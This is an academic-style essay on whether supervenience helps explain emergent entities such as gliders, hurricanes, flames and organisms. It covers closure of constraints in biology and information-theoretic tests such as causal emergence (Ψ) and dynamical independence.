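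Leuenberger uses worlds with a related kind of symmetry to argue that strong global supervenience is too demanding. A glider that had always been travelling would provide such a world, because shifting its whole run by one cell diagonally and four generations in time would leave the run unchanged. So no property that distinguished generation 20 from generation 24 would supervene, in the strong sense, on the glider's pattern.

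Giving the cells names or coordinates would restore position, and so would a landmark. If a block of four live cells is on the grid, the base can include the distance and direction from the block to the glider. Forecasters similarly give a hurricane's position relative to the equator and a line through Greenwich when they report its latitude and longitude. The earlier counting argument does not apply to this base, because the distance between a glider and a block can take an unlimited number of values.

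Other properties supervene only on a base that includes history. Two runs of the Game of Life can have the same present grid, containing a single glider, even if one run began 20 generations ago with the glider already on the grid and the other begins now. The glider is 20 generations old in the first run and new in the second, so its age does not supervene on the present grid, however large. Whether Friday's hurricane is the same one as Monday's may also depend on what happened in between.

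Philosophers call this the problem of identity over time, but Sider thinks the name is misleading. Identity supervenes trivially on anything, because a one-to-one pairing never matches one thing with two. The problem is really about persistence. We can ask whether some hurricane existed on both Monday and Friday without asking whether it was Katrina.

Sider divides an object's life into stages, such as the hurricane on Monday and the hurricane on Friday, and asks what makes them stages of one object. People who do not believe in stages can use pairs of an object and a time instead. He formulates the principle that the relation between stages supervenes globally on the qualitative properties things have at each instant, together with their relations in space and time.

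A glider changes gradually, with three of its five live cells staying live from each generation to the next. Each stage therefore overlaps the next, and the rules of the game lead from one to the other. A hurricane also changes gradually. Air moving inwards at 5 metres a second travels only 18 kilometres in an hour, so most of the air in the storm at noon is still there at one o'clock.

A sequence of snapshots may still leave out facts about persistence. Saul Kripke and David Armstrong described a perfectly uniform disk that would look the same at every instant whether or not it was spinning. If the base includes only the qualities present at each instant, nothing determines which part of the disk a second after noon is the same as a given part at noon. Sider mentions a variant that would help, in which the base also includes the persistence of microscopic particles, and the persistence of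 larger objects supervenes on that. This suits a hurricane well, because its molecules' paths are definite enough for this purpose.

Even when the base is a system's history, supervenience does not settle hard cases. Suppose a storm breaks up over land and its remains form a new storm over the sea two days later. Forecasters may count this as one hurricane or two, depending on the rule they adopt. Under either rule, identical histories receive the same count, so the number of hurricanes supervenes on the history. Supervenience therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

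### Whether the moving base is circular

If the base includes relations and history, supervenience holds for everything Abbott wanted to describe. He could still object that this repair relies on the thing it is supposed to explain. The base for a glider's phase is "the cells the glider now occupies", and someone who knew only about single cells could not find those cells without first noticing the glider. If that objection is right, the supervenience claim cannot help anyone discover gliders or explain why there are any.

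A technical point about global supervenience gives this objection some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against building special features into the pairing of things between worlds, because those features would then supervene trivially on any properties. For example, if gliders may be paired only with gliders, every permitted pairing preserves the property of being a glider, so that property would supervene even on unrelated properties. The claim that any two *gliders* with the same arrangement are in the same phase is not trivial in this way, but it takes for granted which things are gliders.

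Regional supervenience partly avoids the problem, because it applies to every region and does not require anyone to recognise a glider first. But it treats all regions alike, so it does not single out those that contain gliders. For example, a five-by-five square of cells has 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible arrangements. Only 16 of them consist of a glider in the central nine cells with dead cells around it, one for each combination of four phases and four directions of travel.

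Once somebody has written down the 16 arrangements, the circularity disappears. A computer can find each isolated glider by comparing every square on the grid with the list, without using the concept of a glider, and other methods look for moving patterns without such a list. So the circularity concerns the order of discovery, and the moving base can be defined in terms of cells. A hurricane has no list of this kind. Meteorologists identify one by its circulation and its sustained winds of at least 119 kilometres an hour, which requires the concept of wind but not that of a hurricane. Wind is one of an enormous number of functions of the molecules, and supervenience does not determine which of them to use.

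The objection is therefore right that supervenience does not find or explain higher-level entities, but this is a fault only if people wanted it to do so. Sider describes a supervenience claim as a "maximally cautious" way of asserting dependence, which all materialists about the mind can accept even if they disagree about whether anyone could reduce the mental to the physical in a finite or intelligible way. A claim designed for such broad agreement is unlikely to include a method for finding higher-level entities such as hurricanes.

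The philosopher David Lewis had a similarly limited aim in an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He imagined a picture made from a grid of a million light and dark pixels, much like a generation of the Game of Life. Lewis concluded that the picture is nothing over and above the pixels, and that an inventory of the world could leave it out and still be complete. This may be right, though according to the encyclopedia, supervenience alone may not be enough to show it. But Abbott is interested in the face that the picture shows, and someone with only the inventory would not know that it showed one.

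Supervenience works better as a test of proposed bases, as it did with diamond and graphite. Kim thought it was a superficial relation that pointed to some deeper one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using it as a filter. With the glider, it showed that the base had to move and to record directions, and that the glider's age also required a record of the past. Abbott's own argument uses the filter successfully to show that a hurricane is not simply the air it contains on Monday. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin describes refuting a reduction in this way as argument by appeal to a "false implied supervenience thesis".

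Abbott's complaint still has some merit. "Supervenience" is a technical term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the notion should be judged by its philosophical fruits. Abbott wrote only that it was less useful than one might have hoped, and anyone who hoped it would explain emergence has reason to agree. But he was wrong to blame most of the trouble on the turnover of matter, because supervenience also fails to select useful variables for a steel rail or a row of five bits, which keep their parts.

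Turnover does make one practical difference. Once someone has identified the electron and nucleus of a hydrogen atom, they can keep using that base for as long as the atom lasts. But a list of the air in a hurricane is out of date within hours. Updating it requires knowing which air the storm is drawing in and throwing out, and that is knowledge of how the storm keeps itself going.

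## Self-maintaining systems and organisation

Gas rises through a candle flame in well under a second, yet the flame can keep roughly the same shape for hours. In *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, the philosophers Campbell and Bickhard use the flame to reach a conclusion much like Abbott's. They argue from the flame's dependence on its surroundings, whereas Abbott argued mainly from the turnover of matter. Other philosophers who study self-maintaining systems accept supervenience and think organisms are special because of the way their parts maintain one another.

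### Flames and their surroundings

Campbell and Bickhard divide stable things into two kinds, much as Abbott does. An atom lasts because it takes energy to pull it apart. A flame lasts only while something keeps it far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which heat and matter have stopped flowing. In the simplest cases this is done entirely from outside, as when pumps feed a chemical bath and remove the waste. A candle flame partly maintains itself. Its heat vaporises the wax and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and the rising hot gas draws in oxygen and carries away carbon dioxide. A bacterium can also change its behaviour to suit the conditions. It keeps swimming while heading towards more sugar, and tumbles when heading towards less.

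Their argument that such things have no supervenience base of the usual kind has four steps:

1. A flame lasts only through exchanges with its surroundings.
2. These exchanges are part of what a flame is.
3. A base, as Kim and others conceive it, contains only a thing's present parts and the relations among them.
4. Such a base leaves out part of what a flame is, so a flame has no base of this kind.

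To support step 2, Campbell and Bickhard imagine slowly warming the air around a candle towards the temperature of the flame. The rising current weakens, and either the flame's own carbon dioxide smothers it or the whole candle melts. This shows that the flame needs cooler air, but not that the air is part of the flame, just as water is not part of the fish that needs it. The argument could omit step 2, because step 1 already raises a problem for a base that contains only the present parts.

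Suppose two candle flames match molecule for molecule at noon, and somebody is about to lower a jar over one of them. The flames are equally hot and bright at noon, but a few minutes later only one is alight. The flame's present temperature therefore supervenes on its present parts and their arrangement, but its survival supervenes only on a larger base that includes the jar and the person holding it.

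The flame's ability to maintain itself could mean that it would keep burning if it had wax and fresh air. Both flames have this ability at noon, just as two identical glasses are equally fragile even if only one is about to fall. This ability supervenes on the flame's own arrangement. The ability could instead mean that the flame will in fact keep burning. In that sense only one flame has it, and the difference between the two lies outside them.

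Campbell and Bickhard borrow another example from the philosopher Paul Teller. Whether a pencil is the longest in a box does not supervene on its own molecules, since somebody can add a longer pencil without touching it. They acknowledge in a footnote that global supervenience can handle such cases by treating the whole universe as the base, but they think this trivialises the notion. However, the base need not be the whole universe, because being the longest supervenes on the lengths of the pencils in the box.

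The size of such a base can be calculated in the Game of Life, because no influence travels faster than one cell per generation. Whether a glider's shape will fill a given 3-by-3 block four generations from now depends only on the 11-by-11 square centred on that block, which contains 121 cells. For 100 generations, the square measures 203 by 203 and contains 41,209 cells. The base for a flame is harder to delimit exactly, but the state of the room is usually enough to determine what the flame does over the next second. Dependence on surroundings therefore refutes supervenience on the parts alone, but does not rule out supervenience on the parts together with whatever surroundings can affect them in the relevant period.

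Campbell and Bickhard come close to accepting this when they discuss physics. They argue that physics has replaced particles with quantum fields, which exist only in patterns of various sizes, so there are no basic things to which every pattern could reduce. They then consider a physicalist who asks whether the truths at the finest level determine all the others. They answer no if those truths cover only small patterns, but "clearly yes" if the truths include relations on the scale of a whole person.

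Even the "no" may be premature, because a list of what is happening at each point, with the points' positions, usually determines the larger patterns. Similarly, a list of the individual bits in a row determines the row's parity, even though parity is a fact about the whole row. Quantum entanglement is an exception, because the separate states of two entangled particles do not determine their joint state. Physicists deal with this by including the joint state in the supervenience base. The real disagreement is therefore with people who think that only the smallest parts have causal powers.

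### Emergence that takes time

The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff goes further. In *In Search of Ontological Emergence* (2014), he argues that the emergence found in self-organising systems, including some cognitive ones, does not involve supervenience at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Supervenience relates what a system is like at one level at a given time to what it is like at another level at the same time.
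2. In self-organising systems, the emergent features and the processes that produce them extend over time.
3. A relation between states at a single time cannot hold between things that extend over time.
4. These emergent features therefore do not supervene on what produces them.

The first premise fits a well-known definition by Kim, in which anything that has the physical base property at some time necessarily has the mental property "at that time". But the general definition of supervenience does not mention time, so either set of properties may extend over a period of time.

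Some flames, for example, flicker about ten times a second. A single snapshot of the gas doesn't have a frequency, but a complete record of the gas over one second determines how often the flame flickered. If two flames go through the same states during that second, they cannot flicker at different rates. The third premise therefore rules out a base confined to an instant, but not one that lasts as long as the process.

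Kirchhoff could reply that this is no longer the relation Kim had in mind. Kim used it to argue that the physical state at a given moment leaves no causal role for the mental state at that moment, and a base spread over a second supports that argument less directly. This is a fair point about Kim, but a weaker reason to give up supervenience altogether, as Kirchhoff and Paul Humphreys do, because the flicker still depends completely on the gas. Neither the record of the gas nor a snapshot of it includes the reason the flickering continues.

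### What counts as a constraint

In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013), the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno accept that an organism supervenes on its parts and their relations, but argue that organisms have a distinctive kind of organisation, which they call closure. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that the parts of an organism produce one another.

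Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give the formal definitions. Suppose a process turns A into B, and that it takes place on a time scale τ, such as a second or a day. A structure C is a constraint on the process at that time scale if it meets two conditions:

- The process runs differently under the influence of C than it would without it.
- The features of C that make this difference are the same after the process as before.

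Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would spread through the body by diffusion, but the vessels channel it close to every cell and keep their shape as it passes. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels, so they are a constraint only on processes that are fast compared with that growth.

The heart seems to break the second condition, because it gives energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the heartbeat gets this energy by using up chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells. They count those chemicals and the moving blood as part of the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its shape, its electrical wiring and the fibres in its cells. This architecture directs the energy into the blood and is almost unchanged after a beat. Whether something counts as a constraint therefore depends on how one divides up the system.

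Enzymes are the clearest case. The bacterium *E. coli* has an enzyme that splits the sugar lactose. Each of its active sites can split about 60 lactose molecules a second, so one reaction takes about a sixtieth of a second. During that time the enzyme binds the lactose and changes slightly, then releases the products and returns to its original form. It therefore satisfies both conditions over one complete reaction, since the lactose splits much faster than it would alone and the enzyme ends up unchanged.

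On a longer time scale, the enzyme is itself a product. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, join amino acids in the order given by a strand of messenger RNA. A bacterial ribosome adds 10 to 20 amino acids a second, so a chain of about 1,000 takes 50 to 100 seconds, several thousand times as long as the reaction. The ribosome and the messenger RNA remain intact during this process, so they are constraints on the making of the enzyme. The enzyme is not a constraint on this process because it does not yet exist.

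The same enzyme therefore changes during a reaction, is unchanged over the reaction as a whole, and is built or broken down over minutes or longer. Under a definition that did not specify a time scale, it would be both a constraint and not a constraint.

A constraint of this sort rarely makes a strictly impossible process possible. Many reactions that enzymes speed up could happen without enzymes, but Montévil and Mossio note that they might take centuries. Constraints pass no energy or matter of their own to the process, but without them it would run too slowly for an organism to live.

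### How constraints maintain one another

One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces or repairs what the first needs to function. An enzyme depends on the ribosome in this way. The dependence is direct for a given feature if no later step helps to make it. In cells like ours, for example, the number of copies of an enzyme depends directly on its messenger RNA, but the enzyme's folded shape depends on that RNA only indirectly, because other proteins act on the chain afterwards.

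A set of constraints is closed, in the strict sense, if it meets these requirements:

- Every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other member.
- For every constraint in the set, at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.
- The set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

A simplified example is an enzyme that helps to make one of the four building blocks of RNA. Ribosomes build the enzyme, and they consist largely of RNA. Each bacterial ribosome contains about 4,500 building blocks of all four kinds, so the enzyme has to carry out its quick reaction roughly a thousand times to supply one new ribosome. Because the ribosome depends on the enzyme only indirectly, a closed set containing both must also include the proteins that carry out the later steps, such as those that help to assemble the ribosome, which ribosomes also build.

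This loop also shows why closure needs several time scales. A constraint has to stay unchanged on the time scale on which it works, so it must be built on a different one. If every constraint took longer to build than to do its work, each would be built by a slower one, and the chain could never return to its starting point. A closed loop therefore needs at least one fast constraint that helps to build a slower one. The RNA enzyme does this for the ribosome. In bone, mineralisation takes longer than making alkaline phosphatase, the enzyme that assists it.

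A closed set still needs energy and matter from outside, and it may depend on constraints that it does not maintain. For example, a bacterium in a flask depends on the glass but does not maintain it. Closure is therefore compatible with what Campbell and Bickhard wrote about surroundings.

Abbott's definition of an autonomous entity covers both a hurricane and a mouse, but only the mouse has closure. Mossio and colleagues count a hurricane, a flame or a convection cell as a single large structure that helps maintain the conditions for its own existence. An organism has many constraints, none of which could maintain itself alone.

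The water cycle falls outside closure for another reason. Clouds become rain, rain becomes rivers, rivers reach the sea, and water from the sea forms new clouds. Each stage supplies matter for the next, but Montévil and Mossio hold that the stages do not constrain one another, and that the ground and the sun constrain the cycle from outside. This simplifies slightly, because a river cuts its bed over thousands of years and the bed channels the river every day. But the river and its bed would be a single self-maintaining structure, more like the flame than the mouse.

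Social groups are harder to classify. Suppose that some members hunt and others cook, and that both activities count as constraints on the flow of energy and matter. Everyone depends on the hunters, but only indirectly, because the cooks must prepare the food before anyone eats. Montévil and Mossio therefore say that the group has a looser kind of closure than an organism. Their conclusion depends on where one draws the line between direct and indirect dependence, and they admit that they do not fully justify making this distinction so important.

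### Objections to closure

Mossio and colleagues also use closure to explain biological function. On their account, a heart has a function because it channels a process and belongs to a closed set. The philosopher Justin Garson objected in 2017 that such organisational theories imply that too many things have functions. For instance, a gas leak in a laboratory might last because the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it, but nobody thinks the leak has the function of knocking out scientists.

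The strict definition can probably exclude the gas leak. The hole is a constraint because it channels the gas and stays the same while the gas escapes, but it does not help to maintain another constraint that in turn maintains it. Panic attacks, another of Garson's examples, are harder to exclude because they can make a person more anxious and so bring on further attacks, inside an organism that already has closure. Defenders of the theory answer that a process can maintain itself and still disrupt the regulation of the whole body.

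*Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* offers a different defence, arguing that Garson misunderstands the role of abstraction in building theories. It treats closure as a very general model, which people should judge by whether it helps them build more specific models and design experiments. Biologists have used the framework this way to model how breast cells form tissue in a three-dimensional culture. The defence is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument about emergence. A model may be useful even if the thing it describes reduces to physics, so success in the laboratory would not show that closure is an irreducible kind of causation.

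A newer objection is that closure describes only part of being alive. Rama, in *Autonomy and Development*, argues that organisms have goals other than maintaining themselves, and that theories of autonomous systems do not solve the puzzles of development. An embryo replaces one organisation with another, whereas a flame keeps roughly the same organisation while its matter changes. Montévil and Mossio allow for this, since they expect constraints to change over an organism's life, sometimes unpredictably. But this does not explain why an embryo develops in one direction, so Rama's objection seems largely right.

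### Irreducible to what?

Mossio and colleagues want closure to be irreducible, so they have to answer Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose a higher-level property M has a base P and seems to cause some effect. P is enough for M, so if M is enough for the effect, P is too. Kim then asks why P should not replace M as the cause. If it does, M plays no causal role.

Campbell and Bickhard reply with the example of a candle flame. If the molecules now in the flame were its base, they would be enough to make other molecules burn later. They call this nonsense, because the process of burning is what brings the new molecules into the flame. But the flame isn't enough to make other molecules burn later either, since it also needs fresh air. The molecules in their present arrangement need the same surroundings as the flame to have these effects, so the example doesn't show that the flame can do anything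 its base can't.

The reply from Mossio and colleagues is more modest. They separate the base on which a property supervenes from the base from which it emerges. A wheel supervenes on its molecules in their actual arrangement because the wheel consists of them in that arrangement, so it has no causal powers beyond theirs. But it can do things that other collections cannot, and they call it emergent relative to those:

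- some of its parts, such as half the wheel;
- the same molecules taken separately, as if nobody had assembled them;
- things outside the wheel, especially those on which it acts.

As Mossio and colleagues define the terms, a property either supervenes on a given base or emerges from it, but not both. Kim, by contrast, holds that an emergent property must supervene on the base from which it emerges. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Kim includes the arrangement of the parts in the base, while Mossio and colleagues leave it out of the bases from which they derive emergence.

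Mossio and colleagues' definition makes emergence very common. Every chemical bond counts as emergent, which they accept so that the whole can be nothing more than its organised parts. The five bits show how little the definition requires. Parity is emergent relative to any four of them, and so is the junk property. Mossio and colleagues could reply that they care about arrangements with effects, and the junk property presumably has none. But then the effects determine which arrangements matter.

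A reductionist who counts relations as lower-level facts can accept nearly all of this. Kim wrote in 1998 that a table with a mass of ten kilograms has causal powers that none of its parts have, and that such powers can be "net additions to the causal structure of the world". Campbell and Bickhard reply that Kim cannot consistently say this, because his earlier work treated the effects of an arrangement as just the combined effects of the particles in it. They think only a process-based view makes arrangements real causes. It is hard to see what observation could settle the dispute, since both sides expect the table to press on the floor with the same force.

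In *Physical Explanation and the Autonomy of Biology*, Hermida and Ladyman (2025) note that people often claim biology is autonomous from the physical sciences but seldom say precisely what they mean. They distinguish five separate claims. Closure may support one such claim without supporting the rest. For example, a biologist may need the concept of a constraint to explain how a cell survives, even though every constraint in the cell obeys the laws of chemistry.

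### Whether a whole acts on its own parts

When an iron wheel rolls down a hill, a molecule in its rim traces a series of arches. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry used this example to suggest that a whole can control its own parts, since the molecule would not follow such a path outside a wheel. Philosophers call such control downward causation. Campbell and Bickhard regard it as a fact that higher-level organisation changes what happens at lower levels, as when prolonged anxiety raises a person's blood pressure.

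Mossio and colleagues distinguish the harmless claim that something large can affect something smaller outside itself, as blood vessels affect the movement of oxygen, from the controversial claim that a whole affects the parts that make it up, which they call nested causation. They see no need for nested causation in biology. Gravity and the forces from neighbouring molecules already explain the path of each molecule in the wheel, so adding that the whole wheel also pushes the molecule would count the same forces twice.

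They treat convection cells the same way. When a cell draws in molecules from the liquid around it, those molecules are still outside the cell. Once a molecule has joined the rotation, its neighbours keep it moving. The cell helps to maintain itself, but it does so by acting on its surroundings, which then supply what it needs.

Organisms look more difficult, since an enzyme acts on sugar that is already inside the cell. Mossio and colleagues answer that only constraints are constituents of the organisation, so the sugar is not one of its parts even though it is within the cell wall. Their conclusion does not depend on this convenient-sounding definition, because even if the sugar is a part of the bacterium, the enzyme is another part acting on it. Similarly, when somebody starts to play tennis, nerves and hormones speed up their heart, and the whole person does not have to act on it as an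 additional cause.

Amin disagrees in *The Philosopher's Error*, using causal constraints to defend the idea that wholes act on the parts that constitute them. The argument is that a whole can be constituted by its parts and also have a causal relation to them. This shows at most that nested causation is coherent. A defender would still have to find a case in which the whole explains something that the parts, their relations and the surroundings do not. Mossio and colleagues allow that such a case may be found, for example if someone proves that no description of the parts and their relations could determine an organism's behaviour. They know of no such proof in biology.

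Kistler (2025) proposes a way of building models that distinguishes causation from constitution. A researcher first builds a purely causal model for each suspected constituent, using experiments that intervene on both the whole and the parts, then combines these into a larger model that marks each relation as causal or constitutive. Such a model could show that a tennis player's heart beats faster during play without treating the playing as a separate force on the heart.

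### What organisation adds to a list

Grinding up a bacterium destroys its organisation, although the list of its molecules may hardly change at first. A list of parts is therefore not enough to determine the organisation. But if two bacteria also match in the positions and motions of their parts, and their surroundings match, they will have the same constraints and behave in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities. In that sense, a base that includes relations already contains the organisation.

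But the organisation may not be visible in the present state. *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems* (Lawhead, 2015) gives an example from the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam. Three bits must be set so that an odd number of them are on, which leaves four of the eight possible states: 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each bit is on in half of the allowed states, and each pair of bits takes all four combinations equally often. Nobody could therefore detect the rule by studying the bits singly or in pairs, even though it means that any two bits determine the third.

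A single state does not reveal the rule either, because the row 001 is possible with or without it. The rule affects which other states are possible. Flipping any one bit of 001 gives a state that is forbidden under the rule and permitted without it. Lawhead uses the example to make sense of strong emergence, which he characterises as a failure of supervenience. But the rule fails to supervene only on the present setting of the bits. In a real device, something has to enforce the rule, such as a circuit that resets the third bit, and a base that includes the circuit determines whether the rule is in force.

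Constraints in a cell are similar. To call an enzyme a constraint is to say how a reaction would go without it, which a description of the reaction alone does not include. Closure also extends over time. Montévil and Mossio write that it "cannot be described at a given point in time", and they think a description of closure in an adult mammal has to cover processes that take a fraction of a second and others that take a large part of the animal's life. A complete physical state, together with the laws of nature, may determine all of these processes, but a biologist would have to work out the consequences to learn which structures maintain which.

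Organisation helps biologists deal with the turnover of matter. Someone who knows that blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen can treat their shape as fixed for the next minute, however many oxygen molecules come and go. They also know that this assumption will fail over months, and that they must then ask what repairs the vessels. A supervenience claim doesn't specify what can be treated as fixed or for how long, even when its base includes every relation in the body. Organisation is a limited guide too, because Montévil and Mossio say that complete descriptions of closure are usually not available, so in practice a biologist has to decide which constraints to include and which time scale to begin with.

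## Mathematical tests for higher-level variables and moving entities

Biologists can seldom list every structure in an organism and work out which structures maintain which others. Some researchers have tried to detect emergence with less knowledge, using measurements of a system's parts over time or the probabilities that one state follows another. Their theories require some form of supervenience as a first condition, which is the main evidence against calling supervenience useless. They add a second condition, much as Shalizi did, to choose among the enormous number of variables that meet the first.

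### Variables that predict themselves

A natural second condition is that a macro-variable should predict its own future, as parity did in the rotating row of five bits. If a row of three bits also rotates one place to the right at each step, the number of bits that are on passes this test because it never changes. Whether bit 1 is on fails the test, because the rows 100 and 101 both have bit 1 on but become 010 and 110, so bit 1 goes off in one case and stays on in the other.

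Let T(x) be the row that follows row x, and let f(x) be the macro-variable's value for x. The variable predicts itself if some function g satisfies f(T(x)) = g(f(x)) for every x. If chance plays a part, the probability of each next value must be the same for all micro-states that share the present value. Mathematicians call such a grouping of states "lumpable".

The second condition also has the form of supervenience, but with a much smaller base than the first. Given the system's laws, it makes the macro-variable's next value a function of its present one.

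The two conditions together are far more selective than the first alone. All 256 yes-or-no properties of three bits supervene on the bits, but only 16 of them predict themselves. The rotation keeps each of the eight rows within one of four groups: 000, the three rows with one bit on, the three rows with two bits on, and 111. A property predicts itself only if it is the same for all the rows in a group, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. All 16 depend only on the number of bits that are on, such as whether it is even or whether it is exactly one. Someone who had never thought of counting the bits could therefore use this test to discover that the count is worth knowing.

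In longer rows, properties other than the number of bits that are on can also pass the test. With four bits, for example, 1100 and 1010 have the same number on but never turn into each other, so a property that distinguishes them can pass. A property that every row has predicts itself perfectly, and so does the complete micro-state, so both pass for uninteresting reasons. A useful test also has to measure how much a variable predicts and compare this with some baseline.

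### Information that no single part carries

The theory in Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), *Reconciling emergences*, makes the comparison with the parts taken one at a time. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information. (The unit unfortunately has the same name as the switches in the row.)

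Rosas and colleagues give supervenience a statistical definition. A feature V is supervenient if adding V to complete knowledge of the current micro-state does not improve predictions of later micro-states. Any function of the micro-state qualifies. So does a noisy reading of it, such as a count of the bits that are on, made by a counter that sometimes miscounts. A philosopher would say that such a reading does not supervene on the row of bits, since the same row can produce different readings. The statistical definition is therefore looser, which suits experimenters because all their instruments have some noise.

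The published version of *Reconciling emergences* points out that features that are not supervenient can pass the theory's main test trivially. Without the first condition, supervenience, a series of measurements unrelated to a monkey's brain, such as the price of tea, could count as an emergent feature of that brain if its past values helped to predict its future ones.

The second condition is that V provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. Stricter versions compare V with pairs of parts or with larger groups. All the parts together still predict at least as well as V, because V supervenes on them. The theory thus reconciles dependence with a kind of autonomy, much like the argument that a wheel can do things its separated molecules cannot. Rosas and colleagues call the result "causal emergence", but with purely observational data "causal" means only that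 one thing helps to predict another.

The extra information comes from synergy, meaning information that several parts provide jointly but not separately. In Bar-Yam's row of three bits, for example, neither of the first two bits reveals the third on its own, but both together do. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has a causally emergent feature exactly when its parts have synergistic information about its future. Measuring synergy directly is difficult in large systems, so they also offer a simpler quantity:

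Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum of I(part j now; V later) over all the parts.

Here I stands for mutual information. If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent.

One of their examples uses parity, and three bits are enough to work it out. Suppose all eight rows are equally likely at first. The next row has the same parity with probability 0.9 and is otherwise random. If the row is now 110, which has an even number of bits on, the next row is 000, 011, 101 or 110 with a probability of 22.5 per cent each, and one of the four odd rows with a probability of 2.5 per cent each. The information that parity carries about its next value is

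1 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)] = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A single bit carries no information about the next row. For example, if bit 1 is on, the current row is still equally likely to be even or odd. Ψ is therefore 0.53. Parity also gives no information about any single bit at the next step. Two of the four even rows have bit 1 on, and so do two of the four odd rows, so bit 1 will be on with probability 0.5 whatever the current parity. Rosas and colleagues call such a feature a "statistical ghost", which persists without affecting any individual part.

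The result depends on how one divides the system into parts. Somebody could record bit 1, bit 2 and the parity instead of the three bits and lose nothing, because bit 3 can be worked out from the other values. But parity is then one of the parts and carries all 0.53 bits by itself, so Ψ falls to zero. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence in their sense is always relative to a division into parts. Switches in a row are an obvious choice of parts, but a meteorologist could divide a storm into molecules, cubic metres of air or layers.

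### Monkeys, fish and random walkers

Rosas and colleagues applied Ψ to recordings from 64 electrodes over the left side of a macaque's brain, made while it reached for things. The position of the monkey's wrist did not meet their supervenience condition, because the electrodes missed much of the relevant brain activity. They therefore trained a program to predict the wrist's position from the electrode signals and used the prediction as V. The prediction supervened on the signals because it was a function of them.

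Over an interval of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275, with an error of about 0.002, and it stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. The information V carried about any single electrode was at most 0.049. As a control, Rosas and colleagues trained the program on shuffled wrist positions, and Ψ was significantly lower. This is decent evidence that information about movement is spread across electrodes. It is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because each electrode records many neurons at once. The team calls the analysis a proof of concept.

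A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum it subtracts can count the same information many times. Suppose three bits always match and never change. Their shared value carries one bit of information about its own future, but so does each of the three, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. The actual synergy is zero, since any one of the bits provides all the information. In a large system, this double-counting can hide real synergy.

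Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by estimating the shared information and adding it back. They tested the method on films of ten small fish called ayu swimming in a shallow tank, with the centre of the school as V. The average Ψ over six recordings rose from −0.01 to 0.98 once they added back the information that all ten fish shared.

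The correction also changed a result for simulated flocks. In the 2020 analysis, emergence seemed to peak in loose flocks that kept forming and breaking up, and Ψ was negative for rigid flocks that circled steadily. With the full correction, Sas and colleagues found that the rigid flocks scored higher. They want to try more settings before drawing a firm conclusion, but the ranking evidently depends on how one treats shared information.

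A positive Ψ can also be misleading. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) calculates Ψ for random walkers on a line, with their average position as V. Suppose ten walkers start from known positions and take independent random steps of the same typical size. By the paper's formulas, the average position after ten steps carries 1.73 bits of information about the average one step later. Each walker's position carries only 0.07 bits about that later average, or 0.69 summed over all ten, so Ψ is about 1.04. The average therefore counts as emergent even though the walkers have no effect on one another. Connecting them with weak springs makes Ψ smaller.

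Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such an average "statistically autonomous" and warn against treating the size of Ψ as an amount of emergence. Their term fits, since the average is autonomous as a variable that people can predict without following each walker. The ten independent walkers are still not an autonomous entity in Abbott's sense, because nothing holds them together or uses energy to keep them going.

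### When the micro-state adds nothing

*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) also begins by defining supervenience in terms of prediction. Once the pasts of the micro-state and the environment are known, a macro-variable's own past must add no information about its future. Under the second condition, a macro-variable is dynamically independent if the micro-state's past adds no information about the macro-variable's future once the pasts of the macro-variable and the environment are known.

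They illustrate this with a galaxy. Its average position and total momentum together perfectly predict their own future values, without any information about individual stars. The present position alone would not be enough, because the prediction also depends on how fast the galaxy is moving. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already noted that a set of macro-variables may do better jointly than its members do separately.

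The noisy parity system shows how this condition differs from Ψ. The table compares three properties of a row of five bits whose parity persists with probability 0.9. One is the junk property from earlier, which is true only of 00101, 01110 and 11000. All figures are in bits of information about the property's next value.

| Property | From its own present value | Added by the whole row | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
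| Parity | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Bit 1 is on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junk property | 0.00006 | about 0.005 | 0.00006 |

The junk property has a tiny positive Ψ because two of its three rows are even, so it gives very weak evidence about parity. It therefore counts as causally emergent if only the sign of Ψ matters. It is not dynamically independent, because the whole row predicts it better than its own past does. Nothing predicts "bit 1 is on", so the row adds no predictive information and the property is dynamically independent. But its Ψ is zero, which leaves parity as the only property that does well on both tests.

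Barnett and Seth acknowledge that a dynamically independent variable may predict itself badly or not at all. *Software in the natural world* (2024), which extends their theory, notes that pure noise can be dynamically independent without any underlying causal structure. This is the main objection to dynamical independence. One could address it by also requiring the variable to carry some information about its own future.

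Whether a variable passes a test can also depend on how much of its past the test includes. In the row of three rotating bits, the present value of bit 1 does not predict its next one. But each setting returns to its starting place after three steps, so the last three values are enough to predict bit 1 perfectly. "Bit 1 is on" therefore fails the one-step test but passes Barnett and Seth's once enough steps have passed. Similarly, a forecaster who knows a hurricane's track over the past day has an advantage over one who knows only where it is now.

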